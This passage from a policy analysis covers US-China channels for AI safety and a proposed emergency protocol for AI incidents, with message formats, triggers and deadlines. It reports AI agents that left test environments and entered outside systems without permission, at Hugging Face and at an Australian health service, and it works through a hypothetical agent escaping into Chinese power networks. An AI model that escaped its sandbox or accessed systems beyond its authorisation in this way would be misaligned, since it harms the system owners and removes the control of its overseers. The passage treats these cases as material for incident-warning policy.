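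Around the time of its 2026 meeting in Seoul, the network completed its first guidance for outside testers. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the guidance, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's best performance. Because the guidance is public, Chinese testers can use it without belonging to the network. But the network's American members learn nothing from China in return, and the network's Canadian institute advises withholding test data on weapons and hacking.

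WAICO has the opposite gap. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and describes WAICO as an independent body that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Nine more countries had joined by mid-August. China ratified the agreement in November. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who emphasized practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries. Safety is among WAICO's stated aims but may not become its main work.

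Neither rival signed the Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, probably because the declaration was open to late signatures. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussion but did not sign, and that Google and Meta did not sign either.

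The signatories promise to share information on serious incidents and to build early-warning systems. They have not yet created a new channel for this, and commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Call's value in a rupture would come mainly from the companies. An American laboratory that had promised to share alerts might warn the French or Canadian government, which could pass the warning to Beijing.

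### What the channels share

The arithmetic makes shared weaknesses more important than the number of channels, and the AI channels share several.

- **People.** Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the UN panel, is co-president of LawZero, a research group that signed the Paris Call, and put his name to the London statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. On the Chinese side, one centre at Tsinghua University runs both the talks with Brookings and a separate dialogue with European experts.
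- **Funders.** The Brookings-Tsinghua talks have private money, while the institutes in the network are mostly government bodies that depend on national budgets. The Council on Foreign Relations describes UN agencies competing for a shrinking pool of donations.
- **Hosts.** The United States hosts the UN's headquarters and controls the visas. In 1988 it refused one to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved a session to Geneva to hear him. Meetings in neutral countries would reduce this risk.
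- **Political sponsors.** The official AI dialogue, the incident channel, the planned military memorandum and the trade talks all depend on Trump and Xi.

The shared sponsor matters most. A crisis like the one over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan could plausibly close all the official US-China channels together, so in the arithmetic they are closer to one channel than to four. The unofficial talks have different funders and need no American official's approval, but Chinese experts can hardly attend against Beijing's wishes. The UN bodies are the most independent of the three groups because other countries would keep them running.

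Landau's other condition, that a spare channel must be able to do the same job, is harder to meet. If the official dialogue closed, the UN panel and the unofficial talks could keep comparing evidence on how models fail, but neither could easily replace the incident channel. The panel gave every government the same account of the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but only in September 2026, about two months after it happened. Defenders trying to decide whether they were under attack would have needed that account within hours. The rivals have more spare channels for scientific discussion, which can wait, than for urgent warnings.

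### Objections to having many channels

Critics can fairly say that some of this apparent redundancy is a division into blocs. WAICO and the institutes' network each include only one of the rivals, so neither can directly replace a broken channel between the two. Xiao reports that some in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries concerned with AI supply chains. Bodies founded to compete with each other may even make a rupture more likely.

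Bloc members that have good relations with both sides can still help by carrying messages between them, but only if the blocs remain open. According to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, Washington was drafting a letter in August to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. If those countries complied, the two rivals would lose some of their most likely go-betweens.

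Another problem with having many channels is forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them. In the 1980s, for example, the United States and its allies moved talks on intellectual property from a UN agency into trade negotiations. In AI, China wants the UN to be the main channel, while the United States prefers direct talks and small groups. Forum shopping does damage when states are trying to agree on binding rules, because those who dislike a rule can go elsewhere. It matters less for warnings and scientific exchange, where states need several channels so that they can switch when the usual one closes.

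Extra channels can also weaken responsibility. Scott Sagan, an American scholar of nuclear safety, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure, because each guard assumes that another is watching. An AI company that finds a dangerous fault could tell its own government and assume that officials will warn the rest of the world, while officials assume that the company has told its customers and other laboratories. The Paris Call mentions all these routes for alerts but makes no one responsible for ensuring that a warning arrives. The usual remedy is to give one office the duty to warn and treat the other channels as backups, which keeps the benefit of overlap with little downside.

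Contradictory messages are especially dangerous in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a KGB officer in Washington, Aleksandr Feklisov, discussed terms for a settlement with the American journalist John Scali. The White House took the terms for an offer from Moscow, but historians later found no sign in Soviet records that Feklisov had authority to make one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then sent two letters a day apart with different demands, and President Kennedy's advisers argued over which to answer. But another private channel, between the president's brother Robert and the Soviet ambassador, helped settle the crisis.

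An AI accident could produce the same confusion faster. A company might report a malfunction while its government is still investigating and says nothing, and a scientist on an unofficial call might guess at a different cause. Using fewer channels would reduce the confusion, but it would also remove ways to check a doubtful message. The two governments could instead choose one channel for official messages and use the others to confirm them, but they would need to agree on this before an accident.

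## The case for agreeing on emergency procedures in advance

Before an accident, two governments can agree on which channel is official, what kind of event requires a call, who answers it, what the message contains and how quickly it must arrive. The argument for doing this while relations are tolerable is that once an accident has begun, officials have no time to negotiate and little reason to believe each other.

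### Why agree early

An escaped AI agent can spread through foreign networks within hours, and diplomacy is much slower, even when relations are good. The United States proposed an AI incident channel to China on 20 September 2026, and within a week both governments announced that they had agreed to create one. Eight weeks after the proposal, neither had said publicly who would answer a call or what would justify making one.

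Getting a rival government to believe a message is harder. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that governments know things about their own plans that rivals cannot see, and often gain by misrepresenting them. A government that had launched a cyberattack might well call it an accident, so its rival has little reason to trust a bare assurance. An agreed format can require the sender to include facts the recipient can check, such as the network addresses an AI agent is using. Regular test messages also help, because officials who hear from the other side every week won't be alarmed just by receiving a message.

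Governments also have more reason to agree early. Before an accident, neither knows whether it will be sending the next warning or needing it, so both can accept a duty to warn. Afterwards, the government responsible is tempted to keep quiet. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a promise is believable only if whoever makes it will still have a reason to keep it when the time comes.

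A warning can meet that condition if it also protects the sender. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials see a 10% chance that China will mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate, doing 100 units of damage. A warning would cut the chance to 4%, reducing the expected damage by 6 units. If reporting the accident would do them 8 units of harm through embarrassment and lawsuits, they will not send the warning.

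An earlier agreement can change the result in two ways. A rule that a warning admits no fault might reduce the harm of reporting to 5 units. Breaking the agreement might lead to a loss of 2 units, because China could stop sending its own warnings. Reporting would then gain the sender 6 units of protection and avoid the 2-unit loss, which together outweigh the harm of 5. If the warning did not protect the sender, avoiding the 2-unit loss would not be enough to outweigh the harm, and officials would probably break the agreement.

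A government gains most from sending a warning when the escaped AI agent has already reached the other country and left traces that lead back to its developer. It gains much less from reporting a near miss that the developer contained, because staying silent then carries little risk. States will therefore probably honor a duty to warn about escapes more reliably than a duty to report every failure, though the record on nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks is a better guide than theory.

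### The incident channel from May to November 2026

After the Beijing summit in May, only China announced the AI dialogue as a formal result. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats the lack of a matching American statement as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready. Before the September talks, Chinese state television published two conditions, quoted in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026): the two sides should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first prove that any rules would bind its own companies.

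Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the American proposal in New York on 20 September, after talks with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Bessent called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (2026). Trump seemed less eager, posting on 24 September, the day of his White House talks with Xi, that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", as Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) reports.

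The White House published the American text late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own the next day. According to the White House, the two countries had already "established" the dialogue but had only "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text also includes the agreement to establish the channel. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, while China expected it "in" November.

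Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what each side would tell the other.

Bessent gave the fullest public account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He expected the two sides to exchange testing methods and practices for keeping human judgment in command of AI. He confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue.

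Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, the second day of the APEC summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They seem to have settled little about AI. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). The understanding about human involvement in major military operations rests on Bessent's account. The Chinese version, published by Xinhua, says that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military operations.

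The Chinese account and the American remarks reported from the trip both leave out the incident channel. By 21 November, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was open. It is also unclear whether they counted the Shenzhen meeting as the November exchange. The leaders' next chance to settle the details is their December meeting in Miami.

### The parts of a complete protocol

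A complete emergency protocol has seven parts, and the two governments have published very little about any of them.

| Part | What it settles | Public position by 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which events require a message | "Serious" incidents, with no definition |
| Contact points | Which offices send and answer | Nothing |
| Authenticated format | What a message contains, and how the recipient knows it is genuine | Nothing |
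| Deadline | How soon the first message and the updates are due | Prompt warning, with no number of hours |
| No-admission clause | Whether anyone can use a warning as proof of fault | Nothing |
| Drills | How staff practise | Nothing |
| Continuation rule | Whether the channel stays open when other talks stop | Nothing |

Outside proposals deal mostly with the first two parts. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants an "AI red phone" for urgent concerns, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", and a regular working group that includes scientists and companies. Asia Society expects a looser arrangement to take at least one or two years. In that arrangement, expert bodies would compare how they evaluate models, diplomats and security officials would oversee them, and the governments would start with dangers both already recognise, such as hacking and biological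 weapons.

A trigger works best if it describes something staff can observe. Experts might argue for days over whether a developer has lost control of a model, but they can quickly establish whether the model has entered a foreign computer system without permission. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model under internal training and evaluation entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the same thing happened in China, officials could argue over whether it was "serious", but it would plainly count as unauthorised entry.

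Secrecy would make it hard to agree on a trigger based on what a model can do. Under an American executive order of June 2026, security agencies are developing a classified test to decide which models have dangerous hacking abilities, so Washington could hardly share that threshold with Beijing. The Center for American Progress' definition would also be a poor trigger for warnings, because it is mainly meant for deciding when both countries should slow AI development, and governments should call each other on much weaker evidence than a slowdown would require.

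The two sides may also want different events on the list. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders probably fear an uncontrollable American model more than one of their own. Bessent, in the interview that AsiaOne reported, complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. As EconoTimes describes his plan, each government would report serious incidents involving its own models. That rule would cover a model that escapes from a laboratory, but it doesn't specify who should report when criminals in a third country misuse a model that a Chinese company has published for anyone to download.

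Choosing contact points is difficult because in both countries, as Xiao also found, the people with expertise mostly lack authority. Asia Society goes through the American candidates:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, knows most about testing advanced models, but its agreements with AI companies are voluntary and it cannot block a release.
- The National Security Agency has both expertise and influence, but Chinese officials may doubt a warning from an intelligence service.
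- The Treasury has the lead because Bessent runs the trade talks, but his staff is small and AI is not its usual work.

China divides responsibility for AI among its internet regulator, several ministries and the security services, and has not clearly given anyone the job of assessing the most advanced models. The protocol should name the office each government chooses, not the person who runs it, because officials can leave suddenly. In April 2026, for example, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days after he started. Each government also needs to require companies to alert it quickly, since they will usually know about an emergency first.

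An authenticated message carries a digital signature, which lets the recipient tell it from a forgery. The two offices have to exchange the keys for checking signatures beforehand, ideally in person, because they could not be sure who sent a key that arrived by email during a crisis. They should also agree on fixed message fields in both languages, so that nobody has to translate technical terms in a hurry.

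The deadline should run from the moment a company notices the event, since understanding the cause may take weeks. A first message might be due within two hours, even if half the fields read "unknown", with updates at fixed times after that. Early messages will sometimes be wrong, so the format should separate confirmed facts from guesses. Recipients also need deadlines for acknowledging the message and reporting what they see on their own networks. EconoTimes found nothing public about what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without a common understanding of how to respond, either side could still misread a technical fault as an attack.

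### Keeping the channel in use

A company whose model has escaped has legal reasons to say as little as possible. American state attorneys general, for example, have opened investigations into OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. A no-admission clause would stop either government from treating a warning as a confession, though each could still use evidence it had gathered itself. But an understanding between two presidents probably would not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs, so Congress would have to pass a law to protect companies that report.

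Staff also need practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face incident and take questions. The two sides could go further and replay the incident as a drill. American staff would write the warning they should have sent in July, and Chinese staff would explain what they would have done with it. The drill would show each side how fast the other can respond, which has some intelligence value. But an untested channel is likely to fail the first time someone needs it.

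The continuation rule commits both governments to keep answering when they suspend other talks. Trade is the obvious weak point now. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the New York talks in September as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The dialogue that the leaders announced two days later may be separate from that mechanism, but Bessent leads for the United States on both trade and AI. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed and the trade talks stopped, the AI contacts could easily stop too.

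Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the September agreements as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Trump tied stability to the two leaders, telling Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", as Ng reports. The continuation rule is meant for when one of them is no longer in charge or has changed his mind.

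To make the rule last, the governments could assign the channel to permanent duty offices and require six months' written notice before either side closes it. An angry government could still ignore calls, but staff would not need a new political decision to keep answering them. Closing the channel without that notice would also be an open breach of the agreement, which is more serious than cancelling a meeting.

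### A message about an escaped model

Suppose again that an American agent has escaped from a test into Chinese power networks. The company notices at 05:40 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and tells the American duty office at 06:25. Forty minutes later, the office sends this message:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | First notice of a real incident. Not a drill. |
| Sender and time | US duty office, 07:05 UTC, signed with its registered key |
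| Event | At about 02:10 UTC an AI agent left a test environment at an American company and entered outside systems without permission. |
| Effect in China | Confirmed: entry to two servers at an electricity company in Guangdong. No sign so far of commands to power equipment. |
| Cause | Not yet known. No American agency or company ordered this activity. |
| How to recognise it | Fourteen network addresses and three file names (attached) |
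| How to stop it | The company cut the agent off from its model at 05:55. Programs it installed may still be running. Save copies of the three files, then delete them and cancel the listed passwords. |
| Not known | Whether the agent entered other Chinese systems, or copied the model |
| Request | Acknowledge by 07:35 and send any matching addresses from your records. |
| Next update | 09:00 UTC or sooner |
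| Legal status | This notice admits no fault. |

The denial that anyone ordered the intrusion proves nothing, because an attacker would deny it too. The addresses and file names are much better evidence, since Chinese engineers can compare them with their own records in minutes. If the message leads them to a server they hadn't known about, they have good reason to believe the rest of it, because attackers normally protect access that nobody has discovered.

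An attacker might still give up two servers to keep a third. The protocol should therefore never call for the recipient to lower its defences. It can call only for a delay before retaliation, while engineers on both sides compare their findings.

Sending the message also has a drawback for the American government, because it reveals to China which Chinese power systems were vulnerable, which some American intelligence officials would rather keep secret. Officials are more likely to release the information if the agreed format already requires it than if they have to argue about it in Washington while the agent is spreading.

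## The case that politics overrides institutional design

Message formats, deadlines and notice periods work only if governments still choose to honour them in a crisis. Sceptics make three independent arguments. Some doubt that any rule binds a great power when the stakes are high. Others think a government would be foolish not to use safety talks as leverage. Others argue that governments should sometimes let cooperation stop, because continuing it can do harm.

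### Power, interest and the limits of rules

Realists explain what states do mainly by their power and their fear of each other. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, the American political scientist John Mearsheimer (1994) made the realist case against the hope, common in Washington after the Cold War, that bodies such as NATO would keep the peace. He defined institutions as rules for how states should cooperate and compete. States write these rules and choose whether to obey them, because no higher authority can enforce them.

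Mearsheimer assumed that no government stands above states, that every state can hurt others, and that none can be certain what the others intend. He also assumed that each state wants above all to survive and plans strategically to do so. He inferred that states will fear each other, rely on themselves and try to gain power relative to their rivals. He concluded that powerful states shape institutions to serve their own interests, and that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior".

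He accepted that rivals do cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on arms control. But each worries that the other will cheat, especially over weapons, where the cheater may quickly gain a winning lead. Each also worries that the other will benefit more, a concern known as relative gains.

Joseph Grieco, another realist, expressed the worry about relative gains as a formula in 1988. An agreement is worth V − k(W − V) to a state, where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much it minds the gap between them. Suppose, for illustration, that sharing a testing method would bring the United States 4 units and China 10. If k is 0.5, the agreement is worth 4 − 0.5 × 6, or 1 unit, to Washington, which accepts it. If a crisis over Taiwan raises k to 1, the value falls to 4 − 6, or −2, and Washington withdraws, even though the agreement's text and safety benefits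 have not changed.

The formula also shows that careful design can help by making gains equal. If a warning system brings each side 6 units, W − V is zero and the system is worth 6 units to each side at any value of k. But a government at war may count everything its enemy gains as its own loss, and would then value the system at 6 − 6, or zero.

Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that governments would hardly spend money and stake their reputations on institutions that made no difference. They agreed that states are self-interested and cooperate only where they have common interests. But they argued that, for any given balance of power and interests, it still matters whether an institution exists, mainly because institutions can supply information. A government that knows little about its rival has to plan for the worst, which is expensive.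 Reliable information from an institution lets it plan for more likely outcomes.

As evidence, Keohane and Martin cited Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution at sea, which found that compliance depended on the kind of rule. Rules governing ships' tanks greatly reduced deliberate dumping. This is good evidence that design matters, but the stakes were far lower than in a contest over AI. Keohane and Martin also pointed out that Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that NATO would probably break up without a Soviet threat. NATO had 16 members then and has 32 now, although a realist could attribute much of that growth to the threat from Russia.

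Much of this debate is about whether institutions prevent war, but an AI incident channel has a narrower purpose, which is to carry warnings when relations are bad. Mearsheimer noted that the European powers cooperated a great deal in the forty years before 1914 and went to war anyway. That is a strong reason to doubt that safety talks will keep the peace, but it has little bearing on whether a warning could still get through after war began.

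Keohane and Martin weakened the case for design by conceding that institutions will not matter between two states whose interests conflict perfectly. They also cited work by Duncan Snidal showing that relative gains seldom block cooperation when more than two states are involved or when the total benefits are large. The contest over the most capable AI is mostly between two countries, so the first of these conditions is largely unmet.

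The interests of the United States and China overlap at present. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said in November that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans do. The realist argument is strongest if a rupture would destroy that common interest, and much weaker if it would only make the two governments angrier.

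### Why a government would link the subjects

Linkage means making cooperation on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another. China has defended it openly. In 2021 John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, wanted to keep climate talks separate from other disputes. His adviser Jonathan Pershing told American lawmakers that July that climate and human rights were "things we distinguish, and we can separate out", according to CNN (2021). Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, had dismissed the idea of separating the issues early on, according to Asia Society.

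On 1 September, while Kerry was in Tianjin, Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave him the same answer by video link. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official English text, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), quotes him as saying that if deserts surround the oasis of climate cooperation, "then sooner or later, the 'oasis' will be desertified". People often paraphrase this as saying that climate cooperation cannot be an oasis in a desert. A news report from that week, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*, has "very soon" instead of "sooner or later". The official wording is less of an ultimatum and leaves more time to bargain.

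Wang also told Washington to respond to China's "two lists" of demands as a condition for cooperation. Chinese officials had handed over the lists in July, and the demands included lifting sanctions on Chinese officials and dropping the request to extradite Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou. The two governments still issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow that November, and China suspended climate talks only in August 2022, over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. China seems to have treated linkage as an option to use when the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

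The government that cares less about the subject of a dialogue has more leverage. Suppose a dialogue is worth 10 units to Washington and 3 to Beijing. Beijing loses only 3 by suspending it, while Washington would give up anything worth less than 10 to avoid losing it for good. Beijing gains if the suspension wins it a concession that it values at more than 3.

This creates a problem for advocates of delinking. Catherine Thorbecke writes in her Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". But an official who calls AI safety too important to touch also shows Beijing how much Washington would concede to get the talks back. The declaration protects the talks only if Beijing believes that Washington will concede nothing. Governments that refuse to pay ransom for hostages use the same reasoning, and many find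 the policy hard to keep once someone is being held. If Beijing suspended an incident channel, refusing to make concessions could mean going without warnings for months.

Linking safety cooperation to other disputes gives less leverage when both sides would suffer equally if communication stopped. The harm may be equal for warnings about escaped agents, but it was less equal for the first official AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024. The Chinese delegation there wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which advises Washington to reject any trade of "chips for safety". Chris McGuire gives a similar account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, so both accounts may rest largely on American recollections.

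Two years later, chip controls had almost disappeared from the top-level agenda. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that they were absent from the May summit, partly because China was becoming more self-sufficient and felt less urgency about relief. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the September talks on an incident channel went ahead despite American accusations of AI theft. So the two governments do not always tie safety talks to other technology disputes. But if MLex is right that China's needs had changed, Beijing could revive its demand for relief if they changed again.

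Americans also link safety talks to chip controls. McGuire would confine the talks to safety but tighten chip controls as "maximum pressure", so that Beijing comes to see limits on both countries' AI as being in its interest. He expected tighter controls to extend the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes other experts who think a dialogue would instead require looser controls.

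Chinese officials can reasonably doubt that AI safety was ever separate from geopolitical rivalry. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for cooperation with China on slowing AI development and, in the same essay, for continued American limits on its access to chips. The state-run Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that Chinese diplomats tend to see trust as a condition for cooperation, whereas Western ones expect rules and transparency to build it. If she is right, Chinese diplomats will think Mitrany's plan to cooperate first and let trust follow has the order backwards.

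Linking issues can also sustain cooperation. Keohane and Martin cite the sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War, when members of the European Community could tie their support for Britain's sanctions to a dispute over budget contributions. The two governments could similarly tie an AI incident channel to the trade truce, so that they would lose something they value by closing the channel. But if the truce collapsed, the channel might then close too.

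### When keeping cooperation going does harm

Safety research other than shared tests can also help a rival build stronger AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives two examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to companies short of advanced chips.

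RAND also warns that better safety measures may indirectly encourage a country to put AI that is somewhat safer but still unreliable into its weapons. The United States faced this problem with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It shared the technology with the Soviet Union but withheld it from Pakistan, fearing that Pakistan would keep better-controlled weapons at higher readiness.

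RAND concedes that China's researchers will probably discover most of these methods anyway, but it thinks even a few months' delay could matter. It suggests discussing risk management and incident reporting instead of technical methods. The United States might gain from that, since all three Chinese regulations on AI at the time required some form of incident reporting. This objection therefore counts heavily against joint laboratories but hardly at all against an emergency line.

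Some American politicians have broader objections to talks with China. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May that he thought talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, also a Democrat, was open to them and the Republican James Lankford was in favour, so the disagreement doesn't follow party lines. Former officials answer that Washington would learn about China's advances and weaknesses from the talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may reassure senators, but Chinese companies are already wary of such contact. In July several declined to meet visiting advisers to Congress, during a dispute over whether the Chinese company Moonshot AI had misused Anthropic's models (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*).

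Continuing to cooperate may also reward an aggressor. If China blockaded Taiwan and American scientists still flew to Beijing for a workshop, Chinese leaders might conclude that the blockade had few consequences for them. Western governments paused their Arctic Council work with Russia in 2022 on similar grounds. The objection is much weaker for a warning line, which confers no prestige and protects the victim's allies as well as the aggressor.

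The danger of false reassurance is harder to measure. McGuire thinks China would probably break a substantive agreement and that nobody could verify compliance. A government that trusted such an agreement might relax its own defences. Even an honest dialogue can make the public think that somebody is dealing with the problem. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) notes that neither side agreed at the September summit to slow anything down. The danger is plausible but not demonstrated, since there is no clear case yet of a government using talks to justify dropping a precaution.

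### The claim that nothing survives a major war

The sceptics' most ambitious claim is about a major war between the United States and China. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a major war, AI is a decisive weapon, one that could settle who wins.
2. Countries at war share nothing about decisive weapons.
3. Every arrangement for AI safety cooperation needs the consent of both countries.
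4. Therefore no arrangement survives a major war.

Many people in Washington already talk as if AI were decisive. McGuire calls current models the most powerful hacking weapons ever created, and Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins". This argument depends more on what leaders believe than on what AI can do, because a government will guard a weapon it thinks decisive even if it is mistaken. There would be evidence against the premise if wartime governments treated AI as one useful tool among many, for example by letting their companies keep publishing models and research, or if leaders accepted proof that AI brought only small or short-lived advantages.

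Only a case of enemies in open war exchanging information about a decisive weapon, or at least about how to prevent an accident with it, would refute the claim that belligerents share nothing about such weapons. The nuclear locks don't qualify, because Washington and Moscow were not fighting each other, but they do show that a government can separate a weapon's safety devices from the secrets of its power. It is also unclear whether belligerents would treat all AI as a weapon. An escaped AI agent damaging hospital software in both countries might have nothing to do with the war, but explaining how to stop it could still reveal how a military system works.

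The premise that an arrangement needs the consent of all belligerents would fail if one kept working after a belligerent had rejected it. A government can publish a warning without its enemy's permission, and a neutral country can pass one on. But the enemy must also believe the warning, so the best evidence against the premise would be a case in which it acted on one. Tacit consent is harder to classify, since two enemies might each leave a channel open because it is useful, without agreeing to anything. A sceptic could fairly attribute that to politics rather than institutional design.

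The conclusion is about protection during a war, so a body that only resumes meeting afterwards would not refute it. Most of the main belligerents in the world wars had belonged to the same postal and telegraph unions for decades, so those wars offer examples of both wartime interruption and later revival.

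## What happened to the technical unions in the two world wars

By 1914 governments had already built several single-purpose bodies of the kind Mitrany would later recommend. The world wars show what happened to such bodies when their members fought each other. The main cases are these:

- Twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris in 1865 to agree on rules and prices for telegrams. It merged with its radio counterpart in 1932 to form the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).
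- The Universal Postal Union dates from 1874. Its members promised to exchange letters as if their countries formed one postal territory.
- The International Meteorological Organization, which began in the 1870s, was an association of the heads of national weather services, with no treaty between governments behind it. They agreed on hours of observation and on codes for telegraphing the results.
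- The League of Nations Health Organisation, created after the first war, collected reports of epidemics. By 1926 it was receiving them from 116 countries, according to *Language of health administrations*.

| Body and war | Legal position | Conferences | Office | Exchange between enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph, 1914–18 | Continued | None until 1925 | Open in Bern | Direct traffic stopped |
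| Telegraph, 1939–45 | Continued | None until 1947 | Open in Bern | Direct traffic stopped |
| Post, 1914–18 | Continued | None until 1920 | Open in Bern | Prisoners' letters, and some civilian ones through neutral countries |
| Post, 1939–45 | Continued | None until 1947 | Open in Bern | The same |
| Weather, 1914–18 | No treaty; the association was inactive | None until 1919 | No permanent office | Stopped |
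| Weather, 1939–45 | No treaty; the association continued | None until 1946 | Small office in Lausanne | Stopped |
| Health, 1939–45 | Continued until the League closed in 1946 | An Allied expert meeting in 1944 | About eleven staff in Geneva by the end | Published bulletins that both sides could read |

### Offices that stayed open

The telegraph union survived partly because its treaty let members interrupt service. Under the 1875 convention, any government could block private telegrams it thought dangerous, or suspend the whole service, provided it told the other members. A country at war could therefore cut off its enemy without breaking the treaty or leaving the union. In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles directed the former enemies to apply the old postal and telegraph conventions again.

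Both unions had their offices in Bern. Meyer (1946), an official of the telecommunications office, described it in *L'Union internationale des télécommunications et son Bureau*. The Swiss government appointed its permanent staff of about twenty, checked its accounts and advanced its funds, but the staff were not Swiss civil servants. In January 1915, five months into the First World War, Switzerland moved supervision of the office from its postal department to its foreign ministry, presumably because the work had become more delicate.

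The office's accounts for 1944 are the best evidence that the union continued to exist legally. Meyer lists 88 administrations that shared the costs of the telegraph and telephone service, and 102 that shared the costs of the radio service. Germany, Japan, Britain and the Soviet Union are on both lists, and the United States is on the radio list. These costs totaled only about 529,000 Swiss francs. Switzerland advanced the money, so the lists don't prove that every country paid on time, but they suggest that no major belligerent had given up its membership.

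The conferences stopped all the same. The members had planned to meet in Paris in 1915 but did not meet there until 1925. Italy was due to host the next round in Rome in 1942, but in July 1940, a month after entering the war, it asked the Bern office to tell everyone that the meeting was postponed indefinitely. European governments also shelved a plan they had agreed in 1939 for sharing out radio frequencies. ITU's official centenary history, *From Semaphore to Satellite* (1965), celebrates a hundred years of "successful, uninterrupted progress", but the title of its chapter on the wars more accurately calls them "an Interlude".

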